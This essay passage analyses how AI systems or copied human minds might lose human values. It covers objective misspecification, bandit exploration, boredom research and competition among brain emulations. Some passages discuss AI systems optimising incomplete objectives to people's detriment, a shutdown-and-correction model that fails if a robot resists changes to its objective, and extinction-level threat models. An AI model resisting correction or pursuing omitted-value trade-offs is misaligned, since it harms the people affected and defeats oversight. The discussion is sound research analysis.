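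The spike is even harder to take seriously for human descendants. The engineer's copies would have to agree with her about nearly everything and yet come to love the world she would hate most. A machine with a gap in what it learned about human values seems more likely to have such a spike, though the paper doesn't estimate how likely that is.

### Leaving something out, or keeping everything

The standard formal result on deletion comes from *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021). In its model, a person cares about several attributes of the world, always preferring more of each, and builds a robot whose objective includes only some of them. Resources are limited, so beyond some point more of one attribute means less of another.

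As long as some resources still support an attribute the robot's objective omits, the robot can raise its score by moving a little of them to an attribute the objective includes. It therefore settles on a final state only when every omitted attribute is at its minimum.

Whether this is ruinous depends on how low the minimum is. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that the person's losses can grow without limit if two conditions hold. First, pushing the world far enough in any direction must lead to a state that is either impossible or bad, which happens, for example, when each extra unit of an attribute matters less than the last. Second, at least one omitted attribute must be able to fall very low.

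They illustrate the model with a website that recommends content. It has four attributes: advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and the wellbeing of the community. Worth is their sum, and their squares can't total more than 100. The best possible site scores 5 on each, for a total of 20. A system that optimizes only for revenue and engagement would raise each to about 7.1. If the other two can't fall below zero, the total is about 14.1, so the site keeps 71% of its attainable worth after losing half of its components. If wellbeing can fall far below zero, because misery is worse than the absence of wellbeing, ignoring it could reduce the total by far more than the site ever gained.

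Yudkowsky's examples differ in how much damage a missing value can do. A mind without boredom can at worst remove all novelty from the world, so its damage to that component of value is limited. There is no such obvious limit on how much suffering a mind indifferent to it could allow.

The philosopher Sven Neth has argued that the model considers too few kinds of faulty objective, since an objective could include every attribute and still be simpler than what people want. *Against Proxy Optimization* (Neth 2026) extends the worry to decision theory in general, because people who apply it often have to maximise a stand-in for what they value. Cross and colleagues took up Neth's point about objectives that include every attribute. Their third model covers successors who want more of everything people want more of, but trade those things off differently. It therefore models reweighting, in a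 sense broad enough to include changes in how components combine.

Successors of this kind end up on the frontier, the set of states where no attribute can rise unless another falls. But for any point on the frontier, however bad people think it is, some such successor would choose it. In the paper's example, a restaurant trains a system to care about the number of meals served and how satisfied its customers are, and the system serves as many meals as possible to customers who are not satisfied at all.

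So keeping every component doesn't guarantee a good outcome. But the theorem allows the trade-offs to move by any amount, so it doesn't establish claim (c), that almost any *small* change would be ruinous. The pleasure-lover with a weight of 0.99 and the one with a weight of 0.6 both count as successors of this kind, and only the first does serious damage. The outcome also depends on the shape of the frontier. On some feasible sets no such successor does any harm, and on others the worst one reaches the lowest possible worth, though the paper describes both kinds of set as unnatural.

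In *Extinction Risks from AI*, Kovarik, van Merwijk and Mattsson (2024) formulate a hypothesis that goes further than any of these models. Under their "Extinction-level Goodhart's Law", virtually any goal would lead to human extinction if something pursued it to the extreme. They ask what kind of formal model could test this hypothesis. A four-state model of a railway junction can't, because it includes no people who could help or hinder a machine.

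### Searching less hard

Most of these results concern unlimited optimisation. Carlsmith doubts whether fragility needs anything so extreme, and whether the future will contain it.

People and a paperclip maker have such different values that even mild optimisation leads to different outcomes. A person who tries only moderately hard to live well still makes very few paperclips. As an example of a smaller difference, Carlsmith suggests an AI that tries to be helpful, harmless and honest but has slightly odd ideas of what those words mean. In ordinary circumstances, it would mostly do what a properly helpful system does. It would take an extreme search to end that agreement, and Carlsmith thinks it is an open question how extreme the search must be for a given difference in values.

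The usual argument that such searches will happen relies on what Carlsmith considers a substantial assumption, that any sufficiently capable mind will act as if it were maximising a single score. A mind could care about how it acts as well as what results, or it could get 99% of what it wants from modest resources and have little use for the remaining galaxies. If its values contradict each other, it may be unclear what optimising them very hard would mean. But Carlsmith thinks people with powerful AI might optimise as intensely as any machine, so these doubts apply to human futures too.

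Some researchers want to build systems that deliberately limit how hard they optimize. A quantilizer, which Cross and colleagues mention as a promising design, picks at random from the top fraction of options instead of taking the best one. If our tenant picked at random from the cheapest 1% of her million listings, she would be choosing among 10,000 listings, twenty of them misprints. Her chance of getting a misprint would fall from near certainty to one in 500, and she would still pay a low rent.

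This protects against rare, extreme errors, but it does little about a successor whose weights are wrong. If the successor puts a weight of 0.9 on pleasure, the 1% of ways to divide resources that it ranks highest all give pleasure a share very close to 0.9. The method also needs a decent pool of options to choose from, because the best 1% of random arrangements of matter would still be mostly dust.

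Less optimisation might lead to a better outcome when a successor's target has changed, even though, as Carlsmith points out, "less optimised" sounds like another way of saying "worse". Suppose the successor's target is 3s from the engineer's along a single dimension. If it hits its target exactly, she gets about 1% of the value she could have had. If its results scatter around the target with a standard deviation of 3s, she gets about 20% on average, because some of them land near what she wanted. With a successor that has exactly her values, the same scatter would reduce what she gets from 100% to about 32%. Whether imprecision is better on balance therefore depends on how likely the successor's values are to be wrong.

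### Fewer options and repeated correction

Limiting the options can help even when the successor searches them thoroughly. If the engineer's firm had an unbreakable rule that reserved a fifth of all resources for pleasure and a fifth for novelty, she would be sure of at least 80% of attainable worth, however her copies came to weight the two. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove something similar for a robot that leaves every omitted attribute exactly as it found it, because any gain by its own objective is then a real gain. They admit that this is hard to arrange, because the set of attributes to protect is unknown and presumably large. The firm's rule can also fail if what the copies count as novelty changes. If they restarted each morning from the same saved state, they would report that novelty was getting its fifth even if every day were the same.

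People can correct an AI system's errors without foreseeing them. Grace compared how fast people correct AI systems with how fast those systems gain influence, and Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give a mathematical version of this comparison. In their model, a human checks the world at regular intervals and either gives the robot a new objective or turns it off. If the robot might destroy things for negligible gains, the only safe policy is to turn it off immediately. But if it gives up an attribute missing from its objective only when that helps with a listed one, the human can keep listing whatever she currently cares about most. Each round then improves the world until enough of the attributes matter to her equally. This holds as long as the robot changes the world slowly relative to human reaction time and doesn't interfere with people's ability to change its objective.

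We can make the same comparison for drift. If a target moves away from the engineer's by g in each generation, and a steady pull back towards her values removes a fraction c of the accumulated distance, the distance settles at g/c. With drift of 0.05s per generation and a correction of 10%, it settles at 0.5s and she keeps 88% indefinitely. With a correction of 5%, she keeps 61%. With 1%, the distance settles at 5s and she keeps less than a thousandth of one per cent. Correction therefore doesn't have to be perfect, but if it is a few times too weak, it can save almost nothing.

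## Whether boredom and the wish for novelty would survive

Selection for traits that make people better at their work could limit drift, as could people correcting one another. If the engineer's copies who like new problems build better bridges, her firm will keep choosing them, and the taste for novelty might last without anyone trying to protect it.

In the 2009 essay *In Praise of Boredom*, Yudkowsky argues against relying on this. He calls it a fool's errand to list the most important human qualities, then names sympathy, boredom and consciousness, and says that losing any one of them would eliminate most of the expected value of the future. He adds that people might want to befriend an alien species that had evolved just those three.

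Boredom in his sense is selective. People don't tire of breathing or of living under the same laws of physics, and a scientist who tired of changing her beliefs to fit the evidence would be in serious trouble. Replaying a video game level with slightly different colours doesn't count as novelty, because there is nothing new to learn. He thinks novelty matters between these extremes, where an activity can teach someone a new insight.

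Other species could differ from us in what they count as new and in how much they value novelty. Aliens who counted a game as new whenever its colours changed by a shade would seem to us to repeat themselves forever. If they instead valued novelty far more than we do, they would never play one game long enough to get good at it, and they might look at one day in one human life and have no interest in the rest of humanity.

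His main claim is that people now want new experiences for their own sake, though evolution may have given them boredom because it made them explore. A machine whose only goal was to make paperclips would explore too. It would devote some of its resources to looking for better methods, and less and less as the improvements got smaller. It would then repeat the best method it had found.

### Two slot machines

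The two-armed bandit, a standard problem in statistics, shows why exploration would dwindle. A gambler faces two slot machines. One pays out on 60% of pulls and the other on 50%, but she doesn't know which is which. She forgoes a tenth of a win, on average, each time she plays the worse machine. But if she gives up on a machine after a few unlucky pulls, she may play the worse one for the rest of her life.

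Lai and Robbins proved a limit on how little she can explore. As *Satisficing in multi-armed bandit problems* (2015) states their result, any strategy that solves the problem must choose the worse machine, on average, at least about

(1/D) × ln T

times in T rounds. D measures how easily the results of the two machines can be told apart. For machines that either pay or don't, *Regret Analysis of Stochastic and Nonstochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problems* (2012) gives the formula

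D = p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q))

where p is the worse machine's success rate and q the better one's. With rates of 0.5 and 0.6, D is about 0.0204, so 1/D is about 49.

| Rounds played | Pulls of the worse machine | Share of all rounds | Typical gap between such pulls by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | about 680 | 0.07% | about 20,000 rounds |
| 1 billion | about 1,000 | 0.0001% | about 20 million rounds |

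These figures use only the leading term of a formula that becomes accurate in the long run, and practical strategies may explore more. One method in *Forced Exploration in Bandit Problems* (2023) guarantees only that the number of bad pulls grows no faster than (ln T)², but even that limit little more than doubles when the number of rounds, T, grows from a million to a billion. Machines with similar rates take longer to tell apart. With rates of 0.59 and 0.60, the same formula gives about 66,000 bad pulls in a million rounds, or 6.6%. That share also falls, to about 0.01% in a billion rounds.

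Most of this exploration isn't the kind of novelty a person would enjoy. Once the gambler has tried both machines, neither is new, and she goes back to the one that seems worse only to check that it is.

A mind with more options would see more variety, at least for a while. In *Curiosity Isn't Convergent*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book, Yudkowsky and Soares imagine a superintelligence that controls a billion galaxies and wants to eat tasty cheesecake, a goal they chose for simplicity and don't expect a real AI to have. It might use up one galaxy, a billionth of its resources, over its first million years, trying every plausible cheesecake and never the same one twice. When further improvements became too small to matter, it would turn the remaining galaxies into the tastiest cheesecake it had found.

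### When the odds change

Suppose the slot machines' odds can change without notice instead of staying fixed. If the gambler's usual machine gets worse, she will see it in her results, but if the other machine gets better, she can find out only by trying it. A strategy that is efficient for fixed odds would work badly, because after a billion rounds it would go about 20 million rounds between tries of the other machine.

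*On Upper-Confidence Bound Policies for Non-Stationary Bandit Problems* (2008) proves this. The proof starts with a strategy that seldom plays a certain slot machine while the odds are stable. It then considers a second game that is identical except that this machine becomes the best one for a while. A gambler using the strategy will probably not notice the difference, and the less she explores, the longer the good stretch she can miss.

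She also has to decide how many old results to keep, since they make her estimates steadier but may be out of date. *Optimal Exploration-Exploitation in a Multi-Armed-Bandit Problem with Non-stationary Rewards* (2014) points out that throwing old results away gives her a reason to explore more. The method in *Forced Exploration in Bandit Problems* uses only recent results and regularly restarts its schedule of exploration.

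How much exploration remains in the long run depends on how fast the world changes. In the setting of the 2014 paper, the gambler's total loss from not always playing the best machine must grow at least in proportion to T^(2/3), where T is the number of rounds. This loss is much larger than with fixed odds, but it still shrinks as a share of the game, from 1% over a million rounds to 0.1% over a billion, ignoring constants.

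The need to explore stops shrinking if the odds keep changing at a steady rate. According to *A Near-Optimal Change-Detection Based Algorithm for Piecewise-Stationary Combinatorial Semi-Bandits* (2019), the best strategies for K machines and N stable periods lose roughly √(NKT) over T rounds, apart from logarithmic factors. If the odds change once every L rounds, then N = T/L, and the loss per round is roughly √(K/L) however long the game lasts. For two machines, this is about 1.4% if the odds change every 10,000 rounds and about 14% if they change every 100. Some of that loss comes from exploring and some from being slow to notice a change, so these figures don't measure exploration exactly, but a gambler can never safely stop exploring while the odds keep changing.

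Yudkowsky's prediction therefore holds for a settled world, like the one in the cheesecake example, where Yudkowsky and Soares specify that each cheesecake's taste stays the same once the mind has learned it. A single mind that controlled everything might leave little that could surprise it. But in a world of rivals who keep inventing things, each rival's inventions would change the odds for everyone else.

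### Whether any capable mind would get bored

Several commenters on Yudkowsky's posts think he underrates how useful boredom is. One argues that getting stuck is a common way to fail at almost any goal, so almost any capable mind will come to dislike it. On this view, human boredom roughly approximates efficient search, and a superintelligence would have a better approximation. In the same commenter's example, a gold-mining agent would never get bored of digging holes but would get bored of unprofitable research.

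The example counts against the objection, because an agent that happily digs identical holes until the end of time is exactly what Yudkowsky was worried about. Like a bored person, the agent can stop an activity, but it does so when it has nothing more to gain from continuing, while a person may stop before then.

A different objection is that even a paperclip maker might never run out of interesting problems, since mathematicians have proved that some kinds of problem have no general method of solution. Another commenter replied that play tends to become less varied as it approaches perfection. Weak players have few workable strategies, middling players have many, and perfect players have few again. Databases of perfect chess endings contain moves that follow no idea a human player can recognise, and experts have finished huge video games in minutes by exploiting glitches to skip nearly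 everything. This is decent evidence about games with fixed rules, but weaker evidence about a world where rivals can invent new moves.

*A mind needn't be curious to reap the benefits of curiosity* identifies the more general mistake of conflating different senses of "curiosity". The word can mean something people enjoy for its own sake, a drive that evolution gave them, or a set of behaviours that help in finding things out. A capable mind needs the behaviours, but it won't necessarily have the enjoyment.

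Yudkowsky and Soares describe how a mind could manage without a drive for novelty. It could estimate how useful a piece of information is likely to be, even when its use isn't obvious yet. For example, it might always investigate a strange squawking in the bathroom, but dig up a discoloured patch of soil only when digging took little effort. If this worked well, the mind would have no reason to make itself enjoy discovery, just as someone who opens car doors to get into cars has no reason to want a drug that makes opening them delightful.

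They concede that some AI systems may acquire drives of this kind, though not the human version. A commenter on *A mind needn't be curious* goes further and expects powerful AI systems to have curiosity by default, because a system that is still learning can't plan its exploration as well as a superintelligence could, and rewarding it for curiosity is an effective way to make it improve. Another commenter elsewhere on the site suggests that a designer who cared only about ability would give an AI boredom in its "childhood" and let it fade as better strategies replaced it.

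Most of this argument concerns minds that start without human boredom. The engineer's copies start with it, and Yudkowsky's reasoning about goals gives a reason to expect them to keep it, because a copy who values novelty would refuse a patch that removed it. She could still lose it if an owner edited her or if her values drifted too slowly for her to notice. In those cases, the main reason for boredom to persist would be that exploration is useful.

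One critic of *Value is Fragile* argues that competition would be enough to preserve boredom. Spiders, sea urchins and most fish seem to live very monotonous lives without distress, while parrots, dogs and people suffer from boredom. The animals that get bored tend to have large brains, long lives and few young, and they tend to live in varied or changing surroundings where they have to adapt by learning. As long as clever minds compete, the critic says, they will keep changing the world, and only minds that keep learning will stay powerful.

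This fits the mathematics of changing odds quite well. Its weakness is the step from learning to boredom, because each parrot or person has to learn about the world separately, but software doesn't. A comment on *A mind needn't be curious* lists the conditions that make curiosity useful. The surroundings must be unpredictable, though not hopelessly so, and the animal must be able to use what it learns, remember it and live long enough for the learning to be worth the effort. Robots that pooled their experience might not need curiosity. Each could stick fanatically to one theory until the robot succeeded or was destroyed, and the others would learn from the result. The population would then explore very efficiently without any curious members.

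### What would be lost if only the useful part survived

Suppose that after many generations the engineer's copies explore only when it is useful. They would still design new bridges as long as new designs saved steel or time. Their bridges would differ with the river and soil, so a visitor might see plenty of variety even after the copies had found the best design for every kind of site.

The copies would have stopped wanting any of it, though. They would no longer read novels, try unfamiliar food or learn an instrument unless it helped with something else. For Yudkowsky and Soares, one advantage of calculated exploration is that useless puzzle games can't distract a mind that relies on it. Someone who loves puzzles would count that as a loss. Another loss is the pleasure of finding something out, which a mind that merely calculated the value of information wouldn't need to feel.

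How much worth would remain depends, as before, on what repeats are worth and on the baseline. If conscious beings spent one galaxy's resources on experiences that never repeated and then stopped, they would probably still have had more variety than all of human history, but almost none compared with a billion galaxies of it. (A galaxy devoted to cheesecake would be much less impressive by either standard.)

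People could stop feeling bored without losing variety. *Against Against Boredom* opposes a proposal to edit boredom out of people once technology has little left to offer them. It compares boredom to a search method that sometimes accepts a worse position to escape a low peak and find a higher one. Removing boredom would make people feel better about their position without improving it. One commenter agrees with keeping boredom, but adds that nobody has to feel it in a world with plenty of interesting things to do, just as people can avoid pain without losing the ability to feel it.

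On that view, descendants who never felt bored could have lost nothing of value, as long as they still chose variety when repetition would have been just as comfortable. Surveying them about how often they felt bored would therefore not show whether they had lost anything of value.

### What boredom does in people

Yudkowsky's distinction between useful exploration and a wish for variety would have little to do with actual human values if people sought novelty only when it was useful. Psychologists have tested something close to that possibility.

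Seiler, Dan and colleagues (2022), in *Experienced entropy drives choice behavior in a boring decision-making task*, had people choose repeatedly between two buttons. One button always showed the same picture, and the other drew its pictures from a collection of 449. Neither brought reward or punishment. In a second version, people heard spoken words instead. Across three experiments with 142 participants in total, people soon avoided the monotonous button in about 80% of their choices.

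Participants' average boredom rating, on a scale from 0 to 100%, rose from 35% before the task to 91% after it. In one experiment with 53 students, those who reported more boredom avoided the monotonous button more strongly, though the correlation was modest (0.32). They rated the task as unpleasant and unexciting, much as they rated imagined boredom, but rated imagined curiosity as pleasant and exciting. So they seem to have been escaping monotony more than pursuing something that interested them.

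The buttons gave participants nothing useful to discover, so their choices suggest that people dislike repetition even when exploring has no benefit. But a habit that is useful in ordinary life might produce the same choices, since people don't stop to calculate whether each click could benefit them. Yudkowsky thinks a means becomes an end in roughly this way. A button-pressing task can't show whether the participants would endorse their dislike of repetition after careful thought.

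Participants rated themselves extremely bored by the end, although most of what they had seen was varied. A random series of pictures is unpredictable, but it doesn't teach anybody much. This fits Yudkowsky's view that the novelty people want has to bring some insight. Poli, Meyer and colleagues found more direct support in *Contributions of expected learning progress and perceptual novelty to curiosity-driven exploration*, where people moved freely between environments with patterns that could be learned despite some noise. People were more likely to stay where they were making more progress. When they moved, they favoured places where they expected to learn and places that looked new. If that is how human curiosity works, descendants who merely liked unpredictable sights would be seeking something different from what we seek.

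People also give up rewards for novelty. *Recurrent Neural Network Exploration Strategies During Reinforcement Learning Depend on Network Capacity* describes an experiment by Gershman and Niv in which participants could choose a familiar option that paid out half the time. They chose a new option in more than 40% of trials, although their earlier experience suggested that it would pay out only 20% of the time. Anyone who did this in 40% of trials would win 38% of the time instead of 50%. They would lose about a quarter of the available winnings, far more than the efficient gambler gives up.

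Modirshanechi, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Novelty as a drive of human exploration in complex stochastic environments*, similarly found that people searching for money explored too much, and that they were drawn to new parts of the environment even when exploring didn't help. But in their model, the balance between novelty and money depends partly on optimism about finding a bigger reward. To that extent, people explored to get money and overestimated their chances. In the task behind *Novelty is not surprise*, people also preferred places they had seldom visited, but they knew a reward was hidden somewhere, so going to unfamiliar places was a sensible way to look for it.

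Brain imaging gives some support to the idea that novelty is rewarding in itself. According to *Striatal Activity Underlies Novelty-Based Choice in Humans*, people's choices were best explained by a model that gave new options a higher starting value than familiar ones. That bonus correlated with activity in the ventral striatum, which also responds to rewards. But money activates the same region, and most people want money as a means to other things, so the activity alone doesn't show that people want novelty for its own sake.

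Most theories of boredom's function treat it as a signal. Westgate (2019) compares it to pain, and says it alerts people that they are failing to engage their attention in something meaningful. *On the Function of Boredom* proposes that it pushes people towards new goals as the feelings attached to the old ones fade, even if the new experience is likely to be unpleasant. In an extreme case, a 2014 experiment described in Farsight's *bored of the future*, psychologists left volunteers alone with their thoughts for 15 minutes and gave them a button that delivered an electric shock. Most had said they would pay to avoid the shock, but many pressed the button.

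The philosopher Andreas Elpidorou goes further and identifies boredom with the role it plays in regulating how people engage with their surroundings. If he is right, descendants who kept something that played this role would have kept boredom. They might still have lost the wish for variety, because a mind that engaged fully with the same moment every time it was repeated would never get bored. Evidence that boredom is useful is a reason to expect something like it to survive, but it doesn't show which activities would set it off.

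### How much repetition people accept

Hanson answered *In Praise of Boredom* by asking whether Yudkowsky had described human boredom or only his own. He wrote that quite a few people are happy to keep winning the same way year after year, as long as the money and status keep coming. When they want something new, such as a car every year or a promotion every two years, they want it as a sign of status and don't expect to learn anything from it.

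Yudkowsky replied that those lives look repetitive only from a distance, and asked whether such people eat the same food every day or see the same film every time they go to the cinema. Another reader thought variety might be more an ideal people hold about life in general than a rule they follow from day to day.

If Hanson is right about status, the wish for new things could disappear when the competition that rewards it ends, and those people would lose nothing they valued for its own sake. But status doesn't explain Seiler's results well, since nobody gains status by looking at a new picture of an ordinary object.

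Many people also enjoy repetition. Philosophy Now mentions jigsaw puzzles and painting by numbers, and a commenter on Yudkowsky's essay pointed to players who race the same tracks in the video game Mario Kart thousands of times. A defender of Yudkowsky answered that practised players notice finer details each time, and that races against friends are never quite the same twice. The defender also counted rewatching a favourite film as a source of novelty. Someone else objected that if that counts as novelty, people should find another word.

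The objection is fair, and the defence also creates a problem for the fragility claim. If very small differences can keep a player's thousandth race worthwhile, they might also preserve much of the value of a future made up of variations on a few excellent experiences. Yudkowsky can say that variations that teach nothing don't count, but then he has to accept that some of what people happily repeat is less valuable than they think.

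Philosophers have argued about whether repetition would make one very long life boring. In *The Makropulos Case* (1973), Bernard Williams discussed a fictional woman of 342 who has become indifferent to everything after being 42 for 300 years. He thought anyone with a settled character would eventually run out of experiences that could matter to them. John Martin Fischer replied that some pleasures, such as good meals, sex and music, can satisfy people repeatedly if the pleasures are spaced far enough apart. A commenter on Yudkowsky's essay makes the same point about eating strawberries every six months.

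If Fischer is right, a repeated experience can be worth nearly as much as the original, so the replaying mind's future would not be worthless. But the pleasures he describes become enjoyable again because other things happen in between. His argument therefore supports the value of a future that rotates through a few thousand experiences much better than the value of one that replays a single experience without a break.

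Both were writing about one person who remembers earlier experiences. Yudkowsky's repetitive future could also contain a trillion different people who each have the same wonderful experience once, and none of them would be bored. When a thousand people hear a symphony for the first time, nobody thinks the last listener's pleasure is worthless because 999 others have had it. Anyone who judges the trillion identical lives nearly worthless must value variety across a whole civilisation as well as within a life. Many people may well value it on reflection, but the boredom experiments give no evidence either way, because they tested only what people do when they themselves have seen the same thing too often.

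## What competition among copyable minds would remove and keep

Whether descendants still want variety, or anything else, depends partly on which of them leave the most descendants. Among people, success at work is only loosely connected to how many children someone has. But a firm with an emulation of the world's best structural engineer could make a thousand copies of her in an afternoon, and none of her mediocre colleague. Over many rounds of copying, desires that made workers slightly more profitable would displace those that made them slightly less profitable.

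### From one copy to a crowded market

Suppose a copy of the engineer earns £50 an hour and the computer that runs it costs £1 an hour to rent. Each extra copy makes the firm £49 an hour, so the firm makes more of them, and rival firms copy engineers of their own. As the copies multiply, clients pay less for bridge designs and computer owners charge more for hardware. Copying stops being worthwhile when a new copy would earn no more than it costs to run. Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, describes this process and concludes that in a perfectly competitive market, emulations would earn just enough to pay for their hardware, bandwidth and other necessities.

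At that point, small differences determine which copies can keep running. If a rival's copy does the same work in slightly less time, its owner can bid slightly more for the hardware, and the engineer's copy can no longer afford to run. This threatens only emulations that live on their wages. A copy that owned a computer, or enough shares to rent one, could keep running even if it were very bad at its job.

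The harshest round of selection might come before any copying, when firms decide whom to scan. In an interview with MIT's Initiative on the Digital Economy, Hanson said that most emulations would be copies of the best few hundred humans. If there were 300, they would be about one in 27 million of the people now alive, and whatever they cared about would spread with their copies. The economist Bryan Caplan, writing on Econlib (2016), expects the people chosen to be rather robot-like already.

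After that, the engineer's line would drift as new variants arise between copyings, when copies live through different experiences or their owners retrain and edit them. The copying itself need not change anyone's values, because software can compare a copy with the original and correct any errors.

### A handicap of one per cent

Imagine that the engineer's copies come in two variants, equal in number at the start. One works as much as it can. The other pays for a little leisure, so each time the first variant doubles, the second ends up with 1% fewer copies than it would otherwise have had. While the workers go from 100 copies to 200, the leisured copies go from 100 to 198. After n doublings, the leisured share of the population is

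share = 0.99ⁿ ÷ (1 + 0.99ⁿ)

| Doublings | Leisured share if leisure costs 1% | Leisured share if leisure brings a net 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 24 | 44% | 56% |
| 100 | 27% | 73% |
| 500 | 0.7% | 99.3% |
| 1,000 | 0.004% | 99.995% |

The right-hand column shows the case where rest reduces the copies' mistakes enough to turn the 1% loss into a 1% gain. The 0.99 in the formula becomes 1.01, and the leisured variant takes over instead. Whether leisure survives in the long run therefore depends on whether its net effect on output is positive or negative. The size of the effect determines how long the process takes.

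No population of copies could double 500 times, because a single copy would become about 10¹⁵⁰ copies and the observable universe contains only about 10⁸⁰ atoms. Selection could go that far only if it continued after growth stopped, with owners deleting some copies to make room for others. This matters to anyone who values leisure, because the number of leisured copies nearly doubles with each doubling of the population, even as their share shrinks, whereas in a population of fixed size they disappear.

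They would also last if something kept restoring them. Suppose that in every round the firm replaces one working copy in a thousand with a new copy from the engineer's original scan, which includes her liking for leisure. The leisured share then settles at 10%, because the replacement rate (0.1%) is a tenth of the handicap (1%). The firm would need a reason to do this, since each replacement loses it money.

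### Bostrom's pessimistic case

The philosopher Nick Bostrom set out the classic version of the worry in his 2004 paper *The Future of Human Evolution*. He contrasts agents who value flourishing for its own sake with agents who care only about surviving and multiplying. The first kind spend some of their resources on things like humour, love, games, art and conversation. If those things don't help them compete, they will be replaced by agents who spend everything on competing.

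Bostrom argues that evolution need not favour creatures who love these things just because it once produced them, since it did so in particular circumstances. Dancing and joking may have spread because they were displays that took a lot of effort, which showed a potential mate or ally that the performer had ability to spare. Software minds might prove their ability with less effort, for example by letting an auditor inspect them. They would then have no competitive reason to dance, and the future could consist of drab, repetitive, very intense work.

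In his other scenario, conscious minds may disappear altogether. An emulation that needs arithmetic could rent a specialised program instead of using its own slow brain. It could then do the same for language, and later for decisions about its own affairs. Each replacement saves money, and there is no obvious point at which the emulation stops being a person. But if specialised programs can do everything a mind does for the economy, and none of them is conscious, the result is a rich and technologically advanced civilisation in which nobody experiences anything.

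Kaj Sotala's *Technology will destroy human nature* (2012) compares technology's effect on human minds to an experiment known as Spiegelman's monster. Researchers gave a virus's genetic material everything it needed to reproduce. Shorter versions copied themselves faster, so versions that had lost the parts they no longer needed soon outcompeted the original. Sotala thinks technology will similarly loosen the constraints on human minds, and that people will be tempted to drop the traits those constraints made useful.

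The experiment shows how quickly copying can strip out useless parts, but the virus needed almost nothing in its tube except the ability to be copied. An emulation that designs bridges needs much more, including an understanding of rivers, budgets and clients. Nobody yet knows how much of a human mind an economy could do without. That is an engineering question, and whether the replacement parts would be conscious is an even harder one. Bostrom presents his scenarios as possibilities, but he does establish that selection is not guaranteed to keep producing joy just because it has done so in the past.

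### Copies that never need a holiday

Shulman's paper describes a more specific threat to leisure. An owner could save the engineer's state when she was freshest and keenest, start a copy from it for each short job, and delete the copy afterward. Shulman thinks this might increase output severalfold on tasks that take less than about an hour, and cites studies of how much fatigue, distraction and boredom with repetitive work reduce people's productivity.

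Those studies are good evidence that rest makes human workers more productive. With saved copies, however, a single holiday could refresh a million workers. Selection would not act against her boredom either, since these copies, like those restarted every morning from the same saved state, would never feel it.

Most people would object to being deleted after an hour's work. Lineages that didn't object would have a large advantage, and Shulman expects them to form "superorganisms", groups of related emulations whose members are willing to sacrifice themselves for the group's aims. Some people already have the necessary attitudes. In one survey of philosophers, more than a third accepted or leaned towards the view that a person survives if a machine destroys her body and builds an exact copy elsewhere. Someone who thinks that way might regard deletion as no worse than forgetting an evening.

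A superorganism could also prevent drift. Its managers could test one saved copy exhaustively, use it to staff an entire bureaucracy, and replace every member with a fresh copy before its experiences changed its loyalties. The values of whichever copy the managers chose would then last indefinitely. Shulman points out that a police force staffed this way could protect a liberal constitution or an appalling dictatorship equally well.

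He sees another danger in leaving superorganisms to compete. If falling slightly behind means ruin, a superorganism can hardly refuse an edit that raises productivity, even if the edit might change its members' values or drive them mad. He says the population might eventually become one that earlier generations would have considered "utterly devoid of value". He therefore hopes that people will shape the first emulations carefully, and that superorganisms' unusual ability to trust one another will then let them create a singleton, a single authority strong enough to control the competition.

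In his reply, *Shulman On Superorgs*, Hanson questions how large such groups would get. In nature and business, close agreement on values is common on small scales and rare on large ones; a brain is more unified than a family, for example, and a firm is more unified than a nation. Hanson thinks this is because the parts of a big system change their values as they adapt to different tasks, and detecting and undoing the differences takes a lot of resources. A group that relies on brief copies of one mind also loses much of its ability to innovate, because it can't easily merge the copies' separate discoveries into one mind. And since evolution has already selected strongly for human loyalty, pushing it further would probably reduce something else, such as mental agility.

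Hanson adds that property rights and contracts could provide most of the gains Shulman describes without requiring emulations to be devoted to a superorganism. Emulations could agree to the terms of their lives, including when those lives would end, before their owners created them.

Hanson has evidence from history, whereas Shulman mostly argues from what software would make possible. But Hanson's evidence comes from creatures that can't be restored from a saved state, and that ability is what would make Shulman's groups easy to control. Hanson's objection about innovation is stronger because it would apply to those groups too. If Hanson is right, the future contains many different lineages that nobody controls. That would be good for variety, but it would mean that a superorganism could not be relied on to end the race.

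### What Hanson's emulations would feel

Hanson's 2016 book *The Age of Em* ("em" is his abbreviation for emulation) describes such a world in detail. Most ems work most of the time for near-subsistence wages. Most are temporary copies, deleted after a short task. Ems live mainly in virtual reality, in a few dense, hot cities. Owners usually copy entire teams together, so a new copy often starts life among colleagues it has known for decades. The typical em feels at least 50 years old, because Hanson expects minds to be most productive around that age.

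Hanson's ems are recognisably people who fall in love, have friends and take pride in what they do, though their world may sound like Bostrom's future of endless work. In a passage Caplan quotes on Econlib (2016), Hanson says that even "poor" ems need not suffer hunger, exhaustion, pain, sickness, grime or sudden unexpected death. In virtual reality a comfortable room costs about as much as a squalid one, so low wages wouldn't mean squalor.

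Caplan objects that owners would have a reason to make ems suffer, because fear motivates people and an em that can't quit can't escape it. Hanson replied on Econlib that most workers in history haven't been slaves, even when competition was fierce, and that threats of pain seem to help only with routine physical labour. He thinks the best comparison for ems is the few hundred most productive people alive today, and nobody gets good work from those people by torturing them.

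Caplan replied that the research behind this concerns workers who are free to leave. Stalin's nuclear scientists weren't, and they did complex, creative work quickly under threat of death. Past slave owners often punished people for failing to meet impossible quotas because they didn't know how much each person could produce. Owners of a thousand copies of the same worker would know very well how much each could produce, which would make threats more effective.

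Neither Hanson nor Caplan has much evidence for the case that matters. The Soviet bomb is a single example, and the scientists who built it may have had motives besides fear. Hanson compares ems with people who chose their work and could quit. But Caplan has identified the central issue, since the answer may depend less on psychology than on whether ems have a legal right to quit.

In *Book Review: Age of Em* (2016), the psychiatrist Scott Alexander doubts that ems would stay human enough to have love lives. In a passage that Hanson quotes in *Alexander on Age of Em*, he expects owners to have them "lobotomized and drugged" until they are incapable of falling in love. He also wonders what it would mean for them to be conscious if they did nothing interesting with their consciousness.

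Hanson replies that Alexander seems to value people only when they are having sex, relaxing or letting their minds wander from work, which he finds ironic in someone so productive. This is a fair answer to the remark about consciousness. The engineer is no less a person when she is absorbed in a bridge, and on some views, absorption in worthwhile work is one of the best things in a life. But it doesn't answer the prediction about lobotomies. Hanson's book assumes an early period when people can copy minds but don't understand them well enough to redesign them, and Alexander's ems might come after that period.

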